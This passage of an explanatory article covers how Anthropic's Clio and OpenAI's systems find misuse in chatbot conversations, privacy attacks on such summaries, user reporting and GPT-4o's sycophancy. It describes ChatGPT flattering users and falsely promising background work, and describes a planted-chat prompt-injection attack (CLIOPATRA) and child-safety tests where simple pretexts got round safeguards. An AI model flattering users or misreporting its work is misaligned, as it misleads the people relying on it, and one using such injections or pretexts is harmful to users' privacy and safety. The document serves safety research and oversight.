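| D | Improve the user's review of their own dentist | (7, 8) |
| E | Explain how to look after a new filling | (1, 9) |
| F | Explain why cold drinks hurt teeth | (3, 7) |

With two groups, k-means can put A, B, C and D together around a center of (8.5, 8), and E and F around (2, 8). Every vector is then closer to its own center than to the other one, so the algorithm stops.

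A larger Claude model names and summarizes each group, using a random sample of 50 descriptions from the group and, for contrast, 50 similar ones from outside it. It might call the first group "Write positive reviews of dental clinics in different voices". Clio also discards groups with too few chats or too few accounts. If the minimum were four accounts, it would discard the two questions about teeth.

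Next, a model rates each name and summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any that could identify a person or a small organization. For example, Clio would remove the review group if the group's name included the name of the clinic. The scale measures only whether someone could be identified, so a summary about severe suicidal thoughts can still get a 5 if it identifies no one.

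Claude also arranges the groups in a hierarchy. The dental reviews might belong to "Write reviews of local businesses", which might belong to "Create marketing content". Analysts can start with a few dozen broad subjects and work down to thousands of narrow ones. At the time, processing 100,000 chats cost about $49.

An analyst who came across the review group might wonder why several people wanted praise for a dental clinic written in invented voices. But the group also includes D, who seems to be an honest patient, so it would be wrong to ban all four accounts. Clio has also removed the clinic's name, which is the best evidence that A, B and C are working together.

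For enforcement, Anthropic therefore runs Clio without the minimum group size or the privacy check, and can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorized employees can see these results. Nobody needs to read chats to produce Clio's usage statistics, but in enforcement, designated staff may read the chats behind a group that looks suspicious. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban anyone based on a group alone.

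### How well does it work?

Anthropic's staff checked the descriptions by reading 200 real chats, half random and half flagged by safety software. They judged 96 percent of the descriptions accurate. Most of the mistakes involved long chats on several subjects, where the model left out some requests and tended to keep the most harmful ones. That suits a safety team, but it could make harmful use look more common in statistics than it is. They also checked 5,904 assignments of chats to groups and found that about 3 percent of the chats in a typical group didn't clearly belong there.

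A larger test used 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio matched 94 percent of them to the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from about 93 percent in Georgian to 95 percent in English. A second set, more relevant to finding misuse, covered 18 harmful or unethical topics such as making illegal drugs. Accuracy on that set was lower, at 84 percent. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write the test chats and to overlap between some of the topics.

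In both tests, Clio formed its own small groups but then assigned them to topics from a list that the researchers supplied. The scores therefore measure how well it sorts chats into known categories more than whether it would discover an unknown one. When Clio also created the broad topics, the researchers judged the results by eye. Most were sensible. For example, the largest share of the chats about academic cheating went into a group about cheating and avoiding detection. But many questions about geopolitics were grouped with requests to fix technical problems.

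To test privacy, the researchers followed 5,000 real chats through the system. Information that could identify a person or a small group appeared in about 10 percent of the original chats, 1.5 percent of the descriptions, and none of the final group summaries. However, they graded this test with Clio's own privacy checker, so a detail it missed would have counted as a success. In a separate test, the checker correctly classified 98 percent of 1,237 examples. Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, unlike *Urania* (2025), a later method that uses differential privacy.

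### What Clio found

In one case, Clio found a large group of chats from many accounts that all asked for search keywords on the same topic. No single chat broke Anthropic's rules. Asking for blog keywords is acceptable and becomes a problem only when someone does it abusively across many free accounts, according to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them.

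Many other accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get Claude to engage in sexual role-play. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content but doesn't usually close an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. A third investigation began with unusually heavy traffic from several accounts and found people reselling access to Claude. In several of these cases, the wording varied enough to get past software that looks for matching text, but the descriptions were similar enough for Clio to group them.

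Clio is also useful when a company doesn't yet know what misuse to look for. Anthropic ran it after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's American elections. For the elections, a model first picked out chats related to American politics or voting. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

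Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its existing classifiers. A Claude model rated how concerning each of 500,000 chats was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average rating in each group with the share of chats that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so either measure accounted for only about half of the variation in the other. The groups where they disagreed most were worth a closer look:

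| Possible mistake | Kind of chat |
|---|---|
| Flagged too often | Advice on résumés and job applications |
| Flagged too often | Programming questions related to security or networks |
| Flagged too often | Combat statistics for the game Dungeons & Dragons |
| Flagged too rarely | Translations of sexually explicit text |
| Flagged too rarely | Requests for an "uncensored" novel with extreme sex and violence (60 percent flagged) |
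| Flagged too rarely | Role-play "without constraints" on sensitive themes (31 percent flagged) |

The résumés probably caused errors because they contain many personal details, which also appear when someone is tracking another person. Developers probably wouldn't have thought to test a classifier on game statistics, so grouping can reveal an error there that a planned test would miss.

The comparison treats the concern ratings as correct, though they also came from a language model. They agreed fairly well with people's ratings of the 200 chats, with a correlation of 0.84. But if the model and the classifiers both rated a certain kind of scam as harmless, the comparison would not reveal the mistake.

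### From finding a pattern to counting it

Grouping can suggest what to look for, and classifiers can then measure how common it is. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did both in *Who's in Charge?* to study disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads someone to false beliefs, to judgments that don't reflect their own values, or to actions that go against those values. The researchers had a model summarize how chats affected users' independence, grouped the summaries, and then used the groups and their own reasoning to define three categories.

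A January 2026 study covers 1,499,397 Claude interactions from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out clearly irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233, or 7.35 percent. A larger model rated these from "none" to "severe" in each category. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study and are shares of all 1,499,397 interactions.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Rate of severe cases |
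|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | A user trusts only Claude to tell right from wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user leaves decisions in many areas of life to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

In this sample, the rates amount to roughly 1,100, 700 and 250 interactions. The researchers also looked for circumstances that might make users easier to influence, and found severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one interaction in 300. About 8 percent of chats about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, the highest share of any topic, compared with less than 1 percent of chats about software.

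These rates do not measure misuse, because the screening step removed users with malicious intent, and someone who asks Claude whether to leave their husband has broken no rule. They do not measure harm either, because a chat rarely shows what a person truly values or does afterwards. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of interactions, and signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over sending a message Claude had drafted, in 0.018 percent. They consider these figures minimums, since many people who regret such a message never tell the chatbot. But they could check the classifiers that detect these signs against only a handful of real cases, so some flags may be wrong.

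The main ratings are uncertain too. On 50 chats with 350 ratings, the model gave the same rating as a person 74 percent of the time and was at most one level away 96 percent of the time. Being one level off can matter a great deal for rare cases. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so if the model rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would add about 0.04 percentage points to the severe rate, around half of the published 0.076 percent. The screening step can make the rates too low. In a test on chats that users had rated, it removed 12 percent of those in which the full analysis found something moderate or severe.

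Grouping the flagged chats also exposed a mistake in one of the study's classifiers. It was supposed to find people who treated Claude as an authority, for instance by calling it "Master". But in some of the chats it flagged, users made Claude call them "Master". This was the second most common type among the 539 flagged chats. Someone who saw only the total would have counted these users as submissive.

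Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that time. The increase could reflect changes in the models, in how people use them or in who leaves ratings, and the researchers couldn't separate these explanations. They examined each chat in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether a user came back day after day for the same kind of advice. Their rates can't be compared with OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which counts people, not interactions, and uses a different definition.

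### Can a model miss a pattern or invent one?

Clio shows only a language model's descriptions of chats, and those can be wrong. The model may take sarcasm literally, misunderstand slang or add something the user never wrote. Sharma and colleagues noticed while developing their study that the group summaries weren't always faithful to the chats. The phrases quoted in these summaries are meant to be illustrative and may not be anyone's exact words.

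Mistakes in describing chats do more damage when many are alike than when they are scattered. If a million chats were sorted into 2,000 groups, each group would hold 500 on average. An error rate of 4 percent, as in Anthropic's check, would produce 40,000 wrong descriptions, or only 20 per group if they were spread evenly. But if a tenth of them contained the same mistake, such as describing game statistics as plans for real violence, those 4,000 chats could form a large and alarming group about something that never happened.

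A safety team can fairly easily catch a pattern the model invented, because authorized staff can open some of the chats and see that they are about, for example, a game. Researchers who have promised not to read the chats can't do this. They can test the same process on public or artificial chats, but those may not contain whatever confused the model.

Missed patterns are harder to deal with. Suppose that ten of the 500 chats in a group about product reviews are requests for fake ones. The model that names the group is given only 50 randomly chosen descriptions, and there is about a one in three chance that none of the ten is among them. Even if one or two are, the model is instructed to choose a name that fits most of the group. An analyst would see a harmless name and have no reason to look further.

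A sample of conversations may miss small operations. If a scam accounts for 500 of the 100 million chats on a service in a week, a random sample of a million would include about five of them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behavior is absent. The conversations of someone planning an abduction alone would probably never form a group of their own.

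Developers could measure part of this problem by planting made-up requests for fake reviews among real chats and checking how many it takes before analysts notice them. The tests of Clio used nearly 1,000 chats per topic on average, so they don't show whether analysts would notice a much smaller group. A suspicious group is a good reason to investigate, but until someone runs such a test, finding none is only weak evidence that a service is free of new kinds of misuse.

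### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a system like Clio for finding new kinds of misuse on ChatGPT. The closest equivalent looks for bad behavior by the model instead of the user. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. The models then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong, and software groups the problems they find. The system uses only conversations from people whose settings allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data.

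Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to finish a task in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. The judges also detected that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o, though nobody had told them to look for this. Users had publicly complained about the same difference, which is some evidence that the method finds real patterns, but also means that this one was already known.

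The judges did catch one probable scam. A user had asked ChatGPT to rewrite increasingly desperate messages begging someone for money or a gift card, and a judge mistook the despair in them for a sign that the user might be upset. Sheahan calls the discovery "a fortunate catch". A scammer who is pleased with ChatGPT's work gives no such sign, so this method would probably miss most successful scams.

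In August 2026 OpenAI previewed another system, Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It is for business customers and developers whose prompts and answers OpenAI doesn't keep. Existing safeguards for these customers check each request separately. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the new system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

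OpenAI's new system analyzes data that stays under the customer's control. If it detects a risk, OpenAI receives a signal with the type of activity but not the text, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. This seems better suited to recognizing known types of misuse than to discovering new ones, because a type of activity must be defined before the system can report it. Anthropic's staff can open conversations to check whether a strange pattern found with Clio is real, but OpenAI's staff can't do this with the new system. They would have to rely on the customer to investigate and share what it finds.

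## Can summaries and redacted chats still expose a user?

Even though it contains no chats, a published percentage or summary can reveal something about one person if a stranger combines it with other results or with facts they already know.

Subtraction can get around a minimum group size, as with the totals for 101 and 100 doctors. Suppose one table shows that a company's classifier flagged 7 of a clinic's 101 employees for signs of suicidal intent, and a second table for the same week leaves out the clinic's director and shows 6 of 100. Anyone who sees both tables can work out that the classifier flagged the director. If the second table had also shown 7, they could work out that it did not flag the director.

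Subtraction can also recover a number that a company has left out. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70 percent show low frustration and 29 percent medium. The one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic considers such a deduction harmful only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person or organization.

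### How random noise hides one person

Differential privacy, which OpenAI uses for its Signals statistics, protects against such subtraction with random noise. Formally, a program M satisfies it if, for any two sets of data x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A record can be a message, a chat or everything from one user, and this choice greatly affects how much protection a user gets.

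With epsilon (ε) at 0, the results can't depend on anyone's data, so they are useless. At 1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. Delta (δ) is roughly the probability that this limit fails, and it has to be tiny. A program that published one complete chat, chosen at random from a million, would satisfy the formula with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of about one in a million, yet it would expose somebody every time.

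For the clinic, the company could add a random whole number to each count before publishing it. At epsilon 1, a standard method adds nothing 46 percent of the time, adds or subtracts 1 about 34 percent of the time, and makes a larger change in the remaining cases. The published counts might be 8 and 6, or 6 and 7. The difference between them no longer settles whether the classifier flagged the director:

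| Published difference | Probability if the director was flagged | Probability if not |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10% | 18% |
| 0 | 18% | 28% |
| 1 | 28% | 18% |
| 2 | 18% | 10% |

About 7 percent of the employees were flagged, so a stranger should start with a 7 percent suspicion that a particular employee was. Seeing a difference of 1 between the published counts should raise that suspicion to only about 10 percent, and no pair of published counts could justify more than 17 percent.

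This protection weakens with each result the company publishes. If it published the same count 100 times with new noise each time, anyone could average out most of the noise. The epsilons of separate results therefore add up, and a company needs to limit the total. In the example, the director's data affects only the first count, but both counts include the other employees, so their total epsilon is 2.

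On the other hand, the guarantee holds even if the stranger knows every other employee's label, while a minimum group size offers no protection in that case. Someone could even create fake accounts so that a very small group reaches the minimum.

### Why rare misuse disappears first

The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the count. At epsilon 1, the typical error is about 1.4, which is negligible for a count of 50,000 but almost half of a count of 3.

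Very small categories may be left out, because even a category name such as "threats against a clinic director" could give someone away. Google's *Urania*, the differentially private alternative to Clio, includes a rule for choosing which keywords may appear. If each chat can contribute one keyword, with epsilon set to 1 and delta to one in 100,000, a keyword's count must exceed 11 after random noise is added. A keyword from three chats then has less than a one in 10,000 chance of appearing, while one from 20 chats almost always appears. If each chat can contribute five keywords, the threshold is 55.

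A larger sample makes it easier to detect patterns that recur across chats, because the noise stays the same size. A new scam that accounts for one chat in 100,000 would appear about once in a sample of 100,000 chats but 100 times in a sample of 10 million. A single person planning an abduction would remain hidden in a sample of any size, because the method is designed to hide anything that only one person's data could reveal.

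### Summaries written from keywords alone

In June 2025, Google researchers presented Urania as a way to discover topics in chats with a formal guarantee. It starts like Clio, with a summary and a vector for each chat, but then differs in three ways:

1. A differentially private version of k-means produces only the centers of the groups, with noise. Each chat joins the nearest center, but nobody outside the system learns which chats went where. The system skips groups whose noisy size is too small.
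2. A model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of chats, from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts in each group and keeps the most common ones.
3. Another model writes the group's title and description from these keywords, without seeing any chats or summaries of chats.

Clio relies on a model to follow an instruction to leave out private details. In Urania, the model that writes the descriptions never receives those details, so it can't repeat them. The fixed keyword list must also be safe, so the researchers built it either from public chats or with a selection rule that protects privacy.

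The Urania paper compares Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chats. The table shows how many of the topics in the Clio-style summaries also appeared in Urania's. The total epsilon here includes clustering, group sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Total epsilon | Topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
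| 5 | 8% |

The noise reduced quality much more than writing from keywords alone, which had little effect. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at epsilon 17 to about 300 at epsilon 5, mainly because private clustering found fewer useful centers. Even epsilon 5, which the researchers call high privacy, allows one chat to change the probability of a result by a factor of nearly 150.

A language model that compared the two kinds of summary preferred Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time. This is only weak evidence that Urania's are more useful, because a model also gave both kinds an average score below 1.4 out of 5. For a chat in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio-style title was "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A safety team looking for fake reviews would learn little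 from titles like Urania's.

The researchers also tested whether an attacker could tell if one sensitive medical chat was among 100 artificial chats. They scored the attack by how often it ranked a run with the chat above a run without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The attack scored 0.58 against the Clio-style system and 0.53 against Urania. With 200 runs, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.04, so this test is weak evidence that the two systems differ.

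### An attack with planted chats

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows a clearer difference with a stronger attack. The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical chats mixed with real ones from a public collection. Their attacker already knows a few facts about the target and plants chats that resemble the target's, hoping Clio will group them all together. Hidden instructions in the planted chats are meant to make the group's summary reveal the target's illness.

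With Claude models running the system and 1,000 public chats in the data, an attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom named the illness correctly in 39 percent of cases. A model with the same facts but no summaries was right in 22 percent. When the attacker guessed only if a summary seemed to contain the answer, every guess was right, but the attacker made a guess for only 17 percent of targets. Larger samples made the attack harder. Among 100,000 chats, it worked on about 2 percent of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

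In this experiment, Clio's automatic privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that gave away an illness and gave more than half of them its best rating, because they contained no names or addresses. Tamkin and colleagues had relied on the same kind of check in their own privacy test.

Annamalai and colleagues then tried the attack on a version of Urania with an epsilon of 25, which makes the formal privacy guarantee almost meaningless. Even so, the attacker's confident guesses were right only 48 percent of the time with Claude models, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary.

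Anthropic has since opened Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to studies by three outside research teams, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*. The teams received only summaries and counts. Before publishing these, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The specialists identified no one, but they linked one group of chats to a popular open source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

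Anthropic considers an attack with planted chats possible but impractical, because the attacker would have to guess when a study takes place, get enough chats into the random sample and get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The Imperial test doesn't settle this, because the specialists worked with finished results and planted no chats. Sampling does protect users, though, because if a study includes one chat in 400, the target's chat has only a 1 in 400 chance of being in it, however many chats the attacker plants.

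OpenAI's fixed labels are less vulnerable to this attack than written summaries, because planted instructions can't add a new label to the list. Annamalai and colleagues suggest that fake accounts could still help a small group reach a minimum size, but they didn't test this on OpenAI's system.

### Newer private methods

Urania protects individual chats, much as Signals protects individual messages. At epsilon 5 per chat, someone with ten chats in the data has a guarantee of only epsilon 50. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a method that first combines each user's chats and limits how much any user can contribute, so that the guarantee covers all of a user's chats together.

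Another approach, which *SHIP* (2026) uses for comparison, is to have a language model invent a list of categories without seeing any chats, and then to sort the chats into it. Such a list can't expose anyone, but it leaves out any kind of misuse the model didn't think of.

Google has also applied Urania to real conversations in which people asked its Gemini chatbot to create or edit images, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). The study doesn't test whether the method can find misuse.

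### What a redacted history still gives away

Redaction changes the text of a chat rather than statistics, and it doesn't mathematically guarantee privacy. If a chat about Julia is redacted to read "[Name] leaves the clinic on [street] at six", a colleague might still recognize her from the rest of the conversation.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested how much a model can infer about a user from a long chat history. In Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, 1,057 people donated their ChatGPT histories and stated their age, gender and country. A language model removed every message it recognized as an explicit self-identification, such as "as a 25-year-old woman", and then guessed each user's details from the remaining messages.

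The study reports the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the model guessed that someone lived in Pakistan, it was right 98 percent of the time, but it recognized only 53 percent of the users who lived there. That gives an F1 of 0.69. A simple average of the two would be 0.76, so F1 penalizes a model that does well on only one of them. The overall scores weight each group by its size:

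| | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model was much better than the simpler program at identifying country and gender, but barely better at identifying age. Among users whose country or gender it identified correctly and consistently, the first 5 percent of the history was typically enough.

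The result for country probably overstates how much thoroughly redacted chats would reveal. Zaman and Garimella used software to detect names of people and places, but only to study what users disclose, not to decide which messages to remove, so some of the remaining messages may have mentioned Lagos or Karachi. Writing in Portuguese also points strongly to Brazil in a group like this, even after names are removed.

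Millions of people share the same country, gender and age bracket, but these details can help identify a user to someone who already has a short list of candidates, such as a manager who knows that one of 12 employees wrote a redacted complaint. Details people mention in passing can narrow the list further. About a third of the 1.24 million messages in the full collection contained personal information, most often about work, education, habits or mood. Only 1.5 percent of those messages were mainly about the user's age and 0.3 percent about their gender, so a filter for explicit statements of age or gender leaves most of the personal information in place.

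Wrong guesses can also do harm. The model misclassified half of the women as men, often because they asked technical questions, and it identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over as being in that age group. It also placed many Nigerian and Pakistani users in the United States or Britain, sometimes because they wrote fluent English. An employer or advertiser who relied on such guesses would treat these people according to a stereotype.

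### Strangers and the company itself

Adding noise to published statistics limits what strangers can learn from them. But a user may also mind that the company itself knows what they wrote, or that an employee or a hacker could open the chat, and noise doesn't prevent either. In the clinic example, the company still has the exact counts, the director's name and the chat that the classifier flagged.

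Keeping the information from the company as well requires restricting what its own computers reveal. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google already uses. A user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service unlocks the data only for those programs, which run in sealed hardware that even Google's staff can't look into. A language model labels the data inside this hardware, and only differentially private totals leave it. Outsiders can check the published code, but they must also trust the chip maker, and some information could still leak through, for example, the timing of the computations.

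That design works for gathering statistics, but a safety team needs to know which account to act on. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing therefore alerts the company to particular cases without showing it the text. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), staff also see how severe each alert is, and OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible CSAM for human review.

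Even a short signal reveals something about a user to the company. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that before any information leaves the sealed hardware, the system must record exactly what it will send, to whom and why, in a log that the user can inspect. In the paper's test, this made tasks take only about 0.4 percent longer. The log would let an innocent user discover and dispute a false alert, but it would also show a scammer what had given them away.

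## What do user reports, ratings and public chat collections add?

People can alert OpenAI to problems that its software doesn't find. They can report an answer, a shared chat or a custom GPT, and they can rate answers with a thumbs up or down. Some also let outside researchers read their chats, so the researchers can study real conversations without depending on OpenAI's labels and totals.

### Who can report what

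People can report only what they can see, and most of them can see very little of what happens on ChatGPT.

| Who | What they can see | How they report it |
|---|---|---|
| A ChatGPT user | Their own chats | Thumbs-down under the answer, then "Safety or Legal concern" |
| Anyone with a link to a shared chat | That chat | A report button on the page |
| Someone using a custom GPT | The GPT and their own chat with it | A menu that offers to report either one |
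| Anyone else | Whatever they come across | A form on OpenAI's website |

OpenAI also accepts reports about advertisements in ChatGPT and posts on its forums. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, people can report a shared chat without signing in, so someone who receives a threatening or defamatory chat can report it without an account.

On its *Report Content* web form, OpenAI asks for the content's web address, if it has one. It asks people who believe the content is illegal to explain why and, if possible, name the law. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to act without enough information. It says that reporters should receive confirmation that their report has arrived, and that it will tell them "as appropriate" whether it took action.

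Automated systems and trained staff review reports about shared chats and GPTs, so a report can lead to a person reading a chat that no classifier had flagged. In its DSA report for 2024, OpenAI said it first checked reported content against its own policies. If the content broke none of them but someone had claimed it was illegal, OpenAI then checked it against the law.

### Why victims rarely report misuse

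A man who asks ChatGPT when his former partner Julia leaves work has no reason to report himself, and Julia doesn't know that the chat exists. The young men whom Date Bait defrauded on Telegram also had no ChatGPT link to paste into a report form. Nothing in a message shows whether a program wrote it, or which one.

These victims can complain to Telegram, their bank or the police, but OpenAI finds out only if whoever receives the complaint passes the information on, as WhatsApp did with the scam center in Poipet.

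User reports are better at catching harmful uses that many people see. Suppose one in 100 people who see something harmful reports it. If 500 people open a GPT that poses as a bank, OpenAI can expect about five reports. If only the scammer sees a chat, OpenAI can expect none, even if the scam costs someone their savings.

Users see ChatGPT's answers, so they can also report harmful ones to OpenAI. But a user who believes a delusional answer has no reason to report it.

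### One reply to 20 reports

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested what happens after someone sends a report. On 16 September 2025 its researchers opened an account as Mimi, an invented 13-year-old girl from Dublin, using a VPN to set the account in Ireland. They held one conversation with GPT-5 about self-harm and suicide and another about eating disorders. When the chatbot did not readily comply, they sometimes wrote "This is for a presentation". It produced a fictional goodbye note from Mimi to her parents and showed what five days on about 500 calories a day would look like, with a warning that such a diet was unsafe.

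The next day the researchers picked the 20 answers they considered most harmful, reported each one separately through the web form, and watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, only one email arrived, after seven days. It didn't indicate which report it was about, address the harmful answers or offer any next step. CCDH's account includes no other comment from OpenAI.

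The test used only 20 reports, but if OpenAI normally answered half of all reports and handled each one separately, the chance of getting at most one reply would be about one in 50,000. A greater weakness than the sample size is that all 20 came from one account on one day and concerned two conversations. OpenAI may have treated them as a single case and meant its email to cover all of them, in which case the test shows how it handled one complaint.

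The test also measured only replies. OpenAI may have read the reports and changed something without telling Mimi, or nobody may have read them. The current form is a poor fit for this kind of complaint. On it, OpenAI says it will notify "the content owner" if it takes action, which makes sense when one person reports another's GPT but not when a girl reports what ChatGPT wrote to her. OpenAI can remove a GPT within minutes, but fixing a bad answer may require changing the model.

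*ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) covered the results on 30 October 2025. A year later the group published another test, in which 41 percent of ChatGPT's answers to simulated children were harmful. The share was 82 percent when the researchers used simple tricks to get round the safeguards. *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives these figures, drawing on the group's press release, and calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm.

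In the second test, ChatGPT wrote a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old, much like the note CCDH had obtained 14 months earlier. Whatever OpenAI did with the earlier reports did not reliably stop ChatGPT from writing such letters. The second test covered answers and alerts to parents, not the reporting form, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI now replies to reports more often.

### Notices and actions in the 2025 DSA report

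OpenAI's yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) count both the reports it receives in the EU and the action it takes there on its own initiative. Many people could file such reports, since ChatGPT's search function alone had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

The edition for 2025 covers ChatGPT and its search function, GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. "Notices" are reports from users or from trusted flaggers, organizations that EU countries have approved for their expertise in illegal content. "Own-initiative" actions are those OpenAI took without a prior notice or official order. OpenAI received no DSA orders from EU countries in 2025.

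It would be natural to compare the number of notices in each category with the number of own-initiative actions, to see which kinds of misuse people notice and which only software finds. But the two numbers count different things. A notice is one submission by one person. An action is one measure that OpenAI takes, and it may take several against the same item. Three invented cases show the effect:

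| Case | How OpenAI learned of it | Notices | Own-initiative actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT that helps people forge passports | Classifier | 0 | 3: a warning, removal of the GPT, a ban |
| Shared chat containing a threat | Classifier | 0 | 1: disabling the link |
| GPT that poses as a bank | Five users | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 4 |

OpenAI's classifier found two of the three items, but anyone who compared the totals would conclude that users had found slightly more than it had. CCDH's 20 reports about one invented girl presumably added 20 notices to the 2025 total.

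The categories of notices and actions don't match either. OpenAI files a notice under the reason the reporter chose, even if its reviewers later decide that the content broke a different rule. If someone reports the fake bank as "violence", the notice still counts as violence, but OpenAI acts on the content as fraud. Notices also include unfounded reports, so a category may have a high count because people complain about it a lot, even if it is uncommon.

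Response times are just as easy to misread. For a broad category, such as the protection of minors, OpenAI publishes the median of the subcategories' medians, without weighting them by number of notices. Suppose the median is two hours for 1,000 notices about dangerous challenges, 60 hours for five notices about a second subject, and 100 hours for three notices about a third. OpenAI would publish 60 hours for the whole category, although it handled about half of all the notices in two hours or less. A published time of "0 hours" means OpenAI typically acted within half an hour.

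Even perfectly matched counts wouldn't fully show what reports add. A classifier might have found the fake bank a day later anyway. But OpenAI could also use the five reports to improve its classifier, and if the classifier then found 50 similar GPTs, all 50 would count as OpenAI's own discoveries.

### When users liked the wrong answers

Users can rate an answer with a single tap, and OpenAI has used these ratings to train its models. The ratings probably contributed to the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had begun to confirm users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

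Part of the training works by trial and scoring. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. Their relative weights matter. Suppose that a user wants to quit their job tomorrow to become a professional gambler, and the model produces two answers:

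| Answer | Main score | Rating score | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting and explains the odds | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Praises the user's courage | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

In this invented case, the flattering answer wins once ratings count for more than a third of the total. If the weights shift too far toward ratings, the model can learn to flatter people even though nobody decided that it should.

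The April update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Ratings were therefore a likely cause, but not the only one. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also cited too much focus on short-term feedback.

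Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, and its separate research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of that process. The clearest warning came from expert testers, some of whom said after spending time talking to the model that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and comparison results than to these impressions, and released the model.

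A larger comparison might not have helped much with the most serious risk. At OpenAI's estimated rate, only about seven people in a test group of 10,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. If a new version raised that number by half, to 10 or 11, the difference could easily be due to chance. Meanwhile, the other users' ratings could make the new version look like a clear improvement.

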